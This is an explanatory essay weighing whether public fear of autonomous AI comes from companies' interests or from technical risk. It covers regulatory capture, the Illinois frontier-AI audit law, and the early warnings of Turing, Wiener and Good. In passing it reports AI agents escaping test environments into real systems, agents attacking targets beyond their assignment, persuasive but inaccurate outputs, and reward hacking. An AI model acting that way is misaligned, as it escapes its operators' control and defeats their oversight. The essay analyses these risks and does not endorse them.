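# Does Public Concern About Autonomous AI Follow Stakeholder Interests or Technical Risk?

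## What the dispute is about

Public concern about autonomous AI is the worry that AI systems will act outside human control, with results that might range from a damaged computer network to human extinction. People disagree about where the worry comes from. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies that train some of the most capable AI models, called their own systems dangerous and asked for regulation and outside testing. The Associated Press asked what they had to gain, in a story that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*.

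The reporters cited politics and money, since US midterm elections were coming and investors expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to go public. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. President Trump had already dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China.

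On the interest account, concern about autonomous AI is mainly produced or steered by parties that benefit from it. The science writer Philip Ball makes a strong version of this claim in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. The technology critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, adds that stories of escaped AI agents win press coverage and impress investors. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects all of these arguments but sorts them into three charges, namely that talk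 of danger advertises AI's power, distracts from nearer harms, and provides a reason to leave the field to a few large firms.

On the technical-risk account, public concern is mainly a response to arguments and evidence about what AI systems can do. The central argument is that companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than all humans, and that nobody knows how to do it safely. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that was debating the danger before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, made this argument in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). The evidence includes the AI agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 and into the systems of real companies. Alexander adds that researchers with no tie to the companies are as worried as company staff. But his evidence is about experts and executives, and the public may worry for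 different reasons.

The two accounts disagree only about what *mainly* drives the concern, so a person can accept parts of both. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and still fears catastrophe, but he told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to prevent one. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, claims that a warning of extinction can also be a sales pitch, which is compatible with the danger being real.

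### What people fear when they fear autonomous AI

AI autonomy is an AI system's capacity to pursue a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Engineers have ranked machines by degree of autonomy since Sheridan and Verplank defined ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea from there to the grading of self-driving cars. AI agents are programs that can take actions such as browsing the web or running code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for them, each named after the user's role.

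Suppose someone asks an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user is an operator, who does the research and asks the agent for a search term or a summary. A collaborator divides the work with the agent. A consultant reviews the agent's plan and answers its questions, an approver hears from it only when it is stuck or needs permission, and an observer just watches. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so the same model could work at any of these levels. An agent that can use only a calculator may run unsupervised without threatening anyone. So part of what people fear in autonomous AI is the decision by companies and their customers to stop checking its work.

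Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can readily stop or correct them. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would define it more broadly, to include a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues note in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses the term more narrowly, for severe cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

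An agent that ignores its instructions until an engineer switches it off an hour later counts as loss of control under the Senate bill but as a reliability problem under the Safety Report. Stix and colleagues address this difference with a scale. A deviation is fairly easy to contain, a bounded loss of control does great damage before people can end it, and a strict loss of control is permanent, as extinction would be. They worry that without such distinctions, exaggerated warnings about small events will make people sceptical of warnings about large ones. A company or campaigner can also exploit the differing definitions by describing a small event in terms that suggest a catastrophe.

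In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control even more broadly, as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. They conclude that people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence, even if no machine takes over. That may well be right, but the public fear in dispute is the narrower one that machines will escape human direction.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. A person can expect AI agents to act in unintended ways every month and still think extinction very unlikely, so concern about such incidents is weak evidence of concern about extinction.

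A system can exceed its authority without any intentions of its own. Developers often train a model towards a goal that only approximates the one they have in mind. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, AI systems that received feedback on their answers were right no more often than before, yet the people judging those answers were more easily persuaded by them. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The Safety Report defines even "deception" by a system's outputs and their effects, so the term does not depend on whether the system is conscious. Words such as "rogue" and "escape" suggest that a system has intentions. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, cite a warning by Johnson and Verdicchio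 that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with the autonomy of the humans who drive technological harm.

Other fears about AI don't involve a disobedient system. Misuse is harm that a person does with AI, as when a criminal has a model write an attack. Job loss, surveillance and environmental damage from data centres are separate concerns, and all of them can arise when the machine does exactly what its owner wants. Journalists mix these categories up. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* has a headline about AI misuse, but it begins with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei on OpenAI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their assignment, which is closer to loss of control. Public concern covers all of these categories. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* (2026) lists job losses, cheating, bad advice and energy use beside the eradication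 of humanity. If someone dislikes AI because she fears for her job, that is therefore not evidence for either account of why people fear autonomous machines.

### Four questions

People arguing about the fear of autonomous AI tend to switch between asking where it began, why it spread, why it is at its current level and whether it is justified.

The fear that machines might take control is much older than AI companies. Samuel Butler explored the idea in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which Alan Turing cited when he raised the same possibility, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes. By Alexander's account, Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. This history is strong evidence against the claim that the companies invented the fear. It does not rule out that they spread it, since a firm can use an old and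 sincerely held idea commercially.

Explaining how public concern spread requires tracing who told whom, when, and with what funding. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that journalists repeat the round-number odds of extinction that AI researchers give them and rarely ask for evidence. If he is right, that helps explain why the numbers spread, though they could still be sound.

Explaining the present level of public concern requires estimating how much each cause contributed. Company warnings and hacking incidents may both have raised concern, one much more than the other, and separating their effects requires comparisons over time or between groups of people. Even an accurate account of how the fear reached the public does not explain why half the public holds it rather than a tenth or nine tenths.

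Whether the fear is justified depends on the AI systems themselves. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties that a system would need to escape control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a phrase that describes the direction and quality of the evidence, not a probability. The evidence comes mostly from artificial settings, and the systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Their affiliation may matter to readers, but the way to test their verdict is to check the grades they gave.

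Jacobin's claim that extinction is a fantasy therefore needs an argument about the technology as well as one about motives. Likewise, showing that the danger is real would not explain why people fear it. Their fear may come from a film or an advertising campaign, and would then rise and fall with films and campaigns.

### Who gains and loses by public fear

A stakeholder is any party that gains or loses depending on how worried the public is, including people who play down the danger and people who play it up.

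For Anthropic and OpenAI, more public fear could bring attention, investors' confidence and rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet. It could also bring limits on their own products and, as Fast Company suggests, turn the public against the brand. Rules that burden smaller rivals would also benefit investors in the leading companies and hurt investors in those rivals. Nvidia sells the chips the industry runs on, so it gains from a calm public and would lose orders in a slowdown. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Trump he agreed that there had been excessive alarmism.

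The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives Meta's Llama and the DeepSeek models as examples. Fear could badly hurt the publishers of such models, because nobody can recall a model after its release and a frightened legislature might forbid publication. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that warnings of an AI takeover are overblown and that centralised control of AI is the greater danger. He now runs his own AI company, so his view, like Amodei's, coincides with a business interest.

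Evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies how fast they improve, get more work when the public is more afraid, and companies would have less reason to give them access if that fear eased. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's access depends on company policy, which also gives it a motive to stay on good terms with the companies. Government testers would gain authority if the public were worried, although Conrad Stosz, who once led the US testing agency, notes that the companies are not asking for more oversight from it. Public fear gives the nonprofits that campaign against existential risk, and their funders, an audience and political influence that they would lose if the public relaxed.

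Critics of the industry also have interests at stake. Pull The Plug, the British campaign that published Jones's essay, raises donations to oppose AI's everyday harms. Distrust of AI companies helps that cause, while fear of extinction competes with it for attention. News outlets can attract readers both by raising alarm and by rebutting it. Zeteo ran an essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares arguing that the threat is real, published Marx's reply the next day, and invited readers to subscribe. Trump benefits from a calm public because the economy relies on AI investment, whereas public worry gives Democratic governors an issue. Workers whose pay depends on the growth of AI also benefit from calm, while those it may displace benefit from anything that slows it.

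### Culture, dread and distrust

Concern might also follow neither the stakeholders' interests nor the evidence. Jedlička grants that financial interests strongly influence the debate, but he adds that psychological, ideological and religious influences also shape it. He argues that people attribute empathy, sociality and agency to AI systems, and that many already feel threatened by machines entering what they regarded as sacred human territory. On this view, someone could dread AI without knowing what it can do or hearing a company's message about it.

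Anthis and colleagues studied how people form interpretations of AI. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals, some in 2021 and the rest in 2023. People made sense of AI through frames, which are ready-made patterns of interpretation, and they argued over how developers make AI, what sort of mind it has and whether to slow its development. People were already seeing minds in programs in the 1960s, when the chatbot ELIZA impressed its users with a few simple rules. Because the interviewees all worked in AI, the study is better evidence of which frames are in use than of what influences public opinion.

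Distrust of companies further complicates the dispute. A person may decide that executives exaggerate the danger, conclude that nobody should trust them with a powerful technology, and end up more worried. Stakeholder interests would then explain the executives' claims but not her fear.

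## How fear of autonomous AI could serve companies and others

Public fear benefits a company only if it leads to a sale, an investment, a favourable law or less criticism. The three charges against the companies are that fear keeps out rivals, advertises AI and distracts from present harms. Each describes a way a company could benefit. All three depend on assumptions about voters, customers or lawmakers, and some of these assumptions conflict.

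### Rules that keep rivals out

The theory behind regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler. In a 1971 article, he attacked the idea that governments regulate only to serve the public by correcting market failures. He treated regulation as a product that firms can obtain from government, often to make it harder for competitors to enter their business. As a rule, he wrote, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

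Stigler argued that a few large producers can band together fairly easily to lobby, pay for campaigns and offer politicians jobs after they leave office. Consumers usually lose because they are numerous, poorly informed and unorganised, according to ProMarket's (2021) account of the article. The companies that train the most capable AI models are few enough to fit this explanation.

Another ProMarket essay argues that Stigler's phrase "as a rule" claimed too much. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the weaker form of Stigler's insight that the economist Sam Peltzman kept. Even rules that improve health or safety can reduce competition. American drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but its costs drove many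 smaller banks out of business. A law can therefore protect both the public and incumbents, so evidence that it helps incumbents doesn't show that the danger was invented.

Stigler's model also assumes that voters are not paying attention, so it fits poorly with a subject that frightens them. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, addressed this gap in a 1983 article. He observed that a well-made regulation can limit competition while citizens believe it serves only the public interest (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025). In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle named the theory after two groups that wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol. According to Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, the bootleggers sold untaxed moonshine and wanted their legal competitors to close for the day. Their profits alone might not have persuaded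 a legislature, but the Baptists, who thought drinking on the Sabbath was evil, gave politicians a moral reason to vote for the ban.

Yandle later went further, arguing that social regulation lasts only when both kinds of group demand it, according to Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014). *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of the theory by another economist with long government experience, finds the pattern everywhere but adds that the winning moral arguments can differ sharply between administrations.

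The bootleggers profited from the Baptists' belief in keeping the Sabbath, but they did not create that belief and would have profited in the same way without promoting it. A company could likewise benefit from fear of autonomous AI without having caused it. Showing that a company would benefit is therefore only the first step in arguing that public concern follows stakeholder interests.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are executives who would make more money if regulation shielded them from start-ups and open-source competitors. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. In 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review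 that large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. The same year, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture.

The charge became more common in 2026. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) claims that executives "engineered a slow-motion panic" while cheap Chinese open-source models were undercutting them. In *The Resurgent Doomers*, the conservative broadcaster Erickson says Anthropic wants the federal government to stop its competitors from advancing before Meta's open models catch up.

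Fear of autonomous AI benefits a company in this way only if it leads to a binding rule that burdens rivals more than the company that asked for it, and if the company gains more than it gives up. Amodei's proposals make it hard for his company to come out ahead. In November 2026 he published five principles for AI legislation, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises with great hostility. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, and the government could block its training or internal use as well as its release. Amodei also wants a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. An executive who wanted only a barrier against start-ups would have little reason to offer the government that much power over his own company's next model.

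Hot Air answers that Amodei doesn't expect the power to be used against him, because the outside testers would come from a movement held together by Anthropic's money, founders and friendships. This charge is more serious than a general complaint about self-interest, since a friendly examiner could apply a strict law leniently. To check it, a reader would have to find out who funds each testing organisation and how that organisation has judged Anthropic's models so far.

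### What a fixed cost does to small and large firms

Whether a rule favours large companies depends partly on how much it costs relative to each company's revenue. Suppose a law made every AI developer spend a hypothetical $5 million a year on audits and paperwork. A firm with $50 million in annual revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, which could turn a profit into a loss. A firm with $50 billion would spend 0.01%, and might gladly do so if the law drove smaller competitors out of the market.

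Now suppose the law covers only firms with more than $500 million in revenue.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if every firm pays | Cost as a share of revenue if only firms above $500 million pay |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The small firm now has a slight advantage over the other two. The $600 million firm is now the most disadvantaged, with a burden about 83 times as heavy, relative to revenue, as the $50 billion firm's. A company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million would take on $5 million in costs for $2 million in additional sales.

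All of this assumes that regulation costs each firm the same amount, whatever its size. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* attributes to Alexander an estimate that safety regulation adds at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model. If the expense does grow with the training run, small and large developers pay about the same proportion, and nobody gains much advantage. But a six-month wait for approval would hurt a start-up with a year's cash left more than it would hurt a rich incumbent, even if the approval were free.

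Illinois has enacted a threshold of this kind. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026, and it was the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The catastrophic risks it covers include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", if that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

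The audit requirement applies only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a large company from avoiding audits by placing its AI lab in a small subsidiary. These developers must hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, in the Washington Examiner, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are both covered.

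The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) gives smaller frontier developers lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. They must also not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. A company that trains below the computing threshold has no duties under the bill. Because the audit requirement depends on revenue, a start-up could raise billions from investors and still avoid the audit until it had sales.

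So SB 315 would be a poor tool for shutting out start-ups, but it could still favour the very largest firms over those just above its threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* makes large developers share the cost of administering the law and caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.006% for one with $50 billion.

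Stigler wrote that industry shapes how a rule is operated as well as how it is designed, and the Illinois law offers his followers more evidence on this point. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers amended the bill to meet concerns from Anthropic, among others, about who could act as an auditor and how to protect company secrets. A company may stop its auditors from taking notes or removing documents, and may redact what it publishes. But the company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, payment cannot depend on the result, and the auditor must disclose conflicts of interest. Those restrictions deal with part of Hot Air's complaint, though they would not exclude an auditor who merely shared Amodei's outlook. The whole industry did not want the law, either. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes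 Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes the audits as contentious among some industry groups.

Companies may also want a safety law because of the other provisions that come with it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the similar laws of California, New York and Illinois already amount to a national standard, because developers operate everywhere. A bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would turn the most ambitious of the state rules on frontier AI into federal law. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that in exchange, industry would get a federal override of many state AI laws, which it has long asked for. A company could reasonably accept audits for catastrophic risk in order to escape dozens of other rules, and that bargain would be a form of capture even if every competitor faced the same audits.

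### Danger as an advertisement

Fear of autonomous AI could serve companies as advertising, even without legislation. According to this theory, people who hear that a machine could end the world will assume it can also handle routine work such as a company's invoices, and investors will see a very powerful product. Goble (2026) reports in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* that the investor Michael Burry called the AI warnings of 2026 self-serving "hype and puffery".

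In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on the hype it attacks. A critic accepts a company's boasts about how powerful its technology is, then warns of the terrible harm it will do. The company gets free publicity, and people stop asking whether the technology works. Vinsel was writing about critics, but an executive who warns about his own product acts as both promoter and critic.

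The warning will help sales only if the audience takes danger as a sign of usefulness, which is doubtful for autonomous AI. A bank buying software wants to know that it will do what the bank asks. News that an agent broke out of its test environment suggests that the agent is clever, but also that it ignores limits, which is a very serious fault in software that will have access to customers' accounts. Danger is a more convincing sign of usefulness when the risk is misuse. A model that could help an expert design a weapon might well help an expert design a drug, and this kind of danger doesn't imply that the model disobeys.

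Investors may reason differently from customers, because they can profit from a boom without relying on the product. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, says that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as to buy Nvidia shares, and that it paid off. Their fear and their optimism about the shares probably both came from a belief that AI would become very powerful. That is consistent with the advertising theory, since someone persuaded by the warnings might also buy the shares. But it is equally consistent with the advisers having reached both conclusions by watching the technology improve.

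Anthropic's flotation is the obvious test of whether warnings about AI help a company to sell shares, but the result is inconclusive. Stoller expected beforehand that the offering would value the company at several trillion dollars. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* suggested that a "commercially useful" version of doom could help to promote a $2 trillion offering. Hot Air later put the valuation at about $1.5 trillion. The warnings evidently did not stop investors from paying a very high price, but no one knows what they would have paid for a company with the same revenue and an optimistic chief executive. OpenAI's behaviour fits the theory less well. An editor's note on Stoller's essay reports that, shortly after he published it, Altman said that going public at that moment would be "ill-advised".

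Most heads of the big technology firms have played down the danger of AI. The leaders of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have all dismissed talk of extinction or called it exaggerated while their companies made fortunes from AI. If fear helped sell AI in general, these leaders should be the ones warning the most. A defender of the theory can reply that their firms already had money and customers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had to persuade investors to fund years of losses. That reply is fair, but it limits the theory to a few companies at one stage of their growth. It also predicts that those companies should sound calmer as they become rich, but in September 2026 they sounded more alarmed.

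### Drawing attention away from present harms

People who make the distraction argument worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's effects on discrimination, privacy and false information, and that companies welcome this. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, describes how this might have happened in Europe. In early 2023, politicians negotiating the EU's AI Act were discussing documented harms. Musk and other executives then called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. By September, the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the language of existential risk and praising voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, Kayser-Bril says, she pushed to weaken much of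 the AI Act.

The argument doesn't require a conspiracy. Kayser-Bril thinks executives are more likely to have noticed how well the story worked than to have agreed on it in a secret meeting. The evidence is suggestive, but it is mostly that one event followed another. A Commission that wanted to help European companies compete might have weakened the law even without a fear of extinction.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restate the distraction argument as premises and a conclusion. According to the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, helps companies frame the discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future too, and these effects distract from real harms today. For each supposed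 effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would lead to distraction.

Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. They think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. It is also unclear why extra investment would draw attention away from present harms, since some of it could pay for work on them.

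They grant that executives are prominent in debates about AI policy, but executives of rich industries usually are, and those in tobacco and energy tended to minimise danger. On how the discussion is framed, they point out that Google's chief executive publicly called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers who complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff alerting regulators to safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted to draw attention to danger.

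California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and President Biden both acted on AI's present harms rather than focusing only on catastrophic risk. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, a regulator worried about bias might order developers to clean their training data, which might do nothing about a system that escapes control. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute. Their argument about causes is persuasive, because the critics needed to show a cause and mostly hadn't. Their examples of what companies say are weaker, because an executive can apologise for biased images and still use superintelligence to change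 the subject later. And a count of bills does not measure how much time legislators, reporters and voters give to each problem. Researchers have since run experiments on that question.

The distraction theory is also hard to reconcile with the capture theory, in which companies frighten the public to get rules rather than to avoid them. Swoboda and colleagues call distraction a risky strategy for this reason, since a scared public would probably demand more regulation of every kind. The two theories are compatible only if companies can choose which rules they get, as they would by accepting audits of catastrophic risk in exchange for an override of state laws. The best case for distraction may therefore rest on the terms of legislation rather than on how much press coverage each subject receives.

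### Those who gain from calm, and those who sell alarm

All three mechanisms can run in reverse. Capture in particular does not depend on fear, because an industry can profit from weak rules as well as from strict ones that hurt its rivals. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare above public welfare, and they list safety among the goals it could defeat. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, similarly write of industry interference and government complicity. On these definitions, a company can capture legislators by persuading them there is nothing to worry about as well as by scaring them.

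Nvidia would lose little from a law like SB 315. An audit does not reduce the number of chips a developer buys, and if the law drove small laboratories out of business, the remaining ones might buy more. But a limit on the pace of development or the size of training runs would hurt Nvidia, and a frightened public is more likely to support one. Whether Nvidia benefits from a calm public therefore depends on which policy is under discussion.

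Publishers of open-weight models have more to fear from the details of liability. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can watch for abuse and shut off customers, but a publisher of open weights can do neither. If a law held original developers liable for everything strangers did with altered copies, open publication could become ruinous. Illinois's law avoids this by not treating the original developer as responsible for a version that an unaffiliated person creates. Fear of autonomous AI could still lead other legislatures to adopt a harsher rule, which gives open-weight developers a strong reason to argue that the fear is silly.

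Several of the people who accuse Anthropic of capture are in this position. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and so does a fund that Ng founded. Alexander points out that LeCun's company is worth $3 billion. Reassurance can also advertise a product, since customers hand more work to software they believe is harmless. And it can distract from the risk of losing control of AI, as when an executive answers every question about that risk by talking about competition with China. None of this shows that Andreessen, Ng or LeCun is insincere, but a reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares has to discount their reassurances for the same reason.

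Advocacy groups that call AI a threat to humanity could come to depend financially on the success of the companies building it. Leicht expects many employees of frontier developers to become very rich as their companies go public and to spend part of the money on AI safety politics. Only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington are in a position to receive it, and he thinks they have every incentive to defend that position against rivals. A group funded this way might soften its demands to please its donors or exaggerate the danger to keep their attention, and outsiders could struggle to tell which, if either, was happening.

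The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. By Stoller's account, his posts drew more than 110 million views and a front-page story in the Wall Street Journal. Stoller, Erickson and Alexander then offered their own audiences explanations of why people were so worried. A story has to hold readers' attention for its publisher to gain from it, and stories about corporate plots do that about as well as stories about killer machines.

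A politician gains from fear of AI if voters connect it to something he promises to do. The fear need not be about machines escaping control. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres, and that the new AI populism is not quite what traditional safety advocates had hoped for. Anger about data centres may be easier to campaign on than a technical argument about control. If so, politicians have reason to welcome public unease about AI but direct it away from autonomy, which is close to the opposite of what the capture theory predicts.

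### Would such a plot make sense?

Besides pointing to worried outsiders and to the executives' early statements, Alexander argues that corporate plots of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

For the outsiders, he cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning (the third was LeCun). Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio turned to activism the same year. Alexander also lists people who quit AI companies and raised the alarm. By his account, Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI, and Coxon probably gave up millions. To illustrate the executives' early views, he uses a New Yorker story about OpenAI in 2017. An adviser whom Amodei had hired proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,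 kept asking how the company could raise more money. In Alexander's telling, Brockman apparently did not see warnings of catastrophe as an obvious way to raise it.

This is strong evidence that executives did not invent a fear they do not feel. It is weaker evidence against Yandle's version of capture, in which sincere believers and profit-seekers want the same law and one person can be both. The Dossier, though very hostile to Anthropic, grants that most of the people warning about AI are sincere. A sincere executive's lawyers can still ask for an exemption, and he may find it easy to believe that the safest rules are the ones his company already follows.

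The interest account does not require a deliberate plot to spread fear of autonomous AI. Executives may say what they believe, notice which parts win applause and investment, and repeat those parts more often. A deliberate plot would probably be foolish, because it would invite the government to inspect and perhaps stop the company's most valuable work, and it would make customers worry that the product might disobey them. Rules with thresholds like the Illinois one would also exempt start-ups. But companies do sometimes pursue foolish strategies, and one that is poor over ten years can still help a company in the six months before a share sale.

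Even a memo in which a chief executive told his staff to talk about extinction to raise money would prove only his motive, and would not show that AI is any less dangerous. Concluding that a claim is false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A locksmith who warns a street about burglaries may want to sell locks, and the burglaries may still be happening. His motive is a good reason to ask the police for figures, since he would probably have given the warning in either case, but it is not evidence that the street is safe. Sincerity doesn't show that a claim is true either, so the Baptists' conviction is not evidence that Sunday drinking was a sin.

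The interest account is a theory about where public concern came from. Motives are good evidence about that, so the account is not an instance of the fallacy. A writer commits the fallacy by concluding that AI cannot escape control because Anthropic profits from this fear, or that AI will escape control because LeCun profits from calm.

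## The case that the fear answers to technical risk

People's motives are not evidence of whether AI could escape control, so the technical-risk account depends on arguments and evidence about AI systems. Three of those arguments come from scientists who had no AI product to sell and no competitors that regulation would hold back.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

In a 1951 talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing supposed that a machine could learn from experience, much as a child does. Such machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so he thought they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". At some stage, he said, we should expect them to take control. In a BBC broadcast the same year, he considered turning off their power "at strategic moments", but thought that humanity would feel greatly humbled even if that worked.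 Turing argued only from the machines' ability, and did not explain why a more intelligent machine would take control instead of continuing to work for its owners.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 1960 article in *Science* that a machine can exceed its programmer, though people took comfort in believing otherwise. Arthur Samuel's draughts program, for example, had learned to beat Samuel. Wiener warned that a machine that finds its own methods may reach its goal in a way nobody wanted. He compared it to the talisman in the story "The Monkey's Paw", on which a father wishes for £200 and gets the money as compensation for his son's death. A machine told to win a war, but given a poor definition of victory, might win on points and destroy the country it was fighting for. Because machines work much faster than people, their owners might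 understand the mistake too late to intervene.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added a feedback loop in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His article opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not trying to frighten anyone.

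An argument free of commercial interest can still be wrong. For instance, I. J. Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

### The modern argument

The modern argument combines Wiener's point about goals with Turing's and Good's about ability. Developers no longer write out how a model should do a task. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, so a model can score highly in ways they never intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

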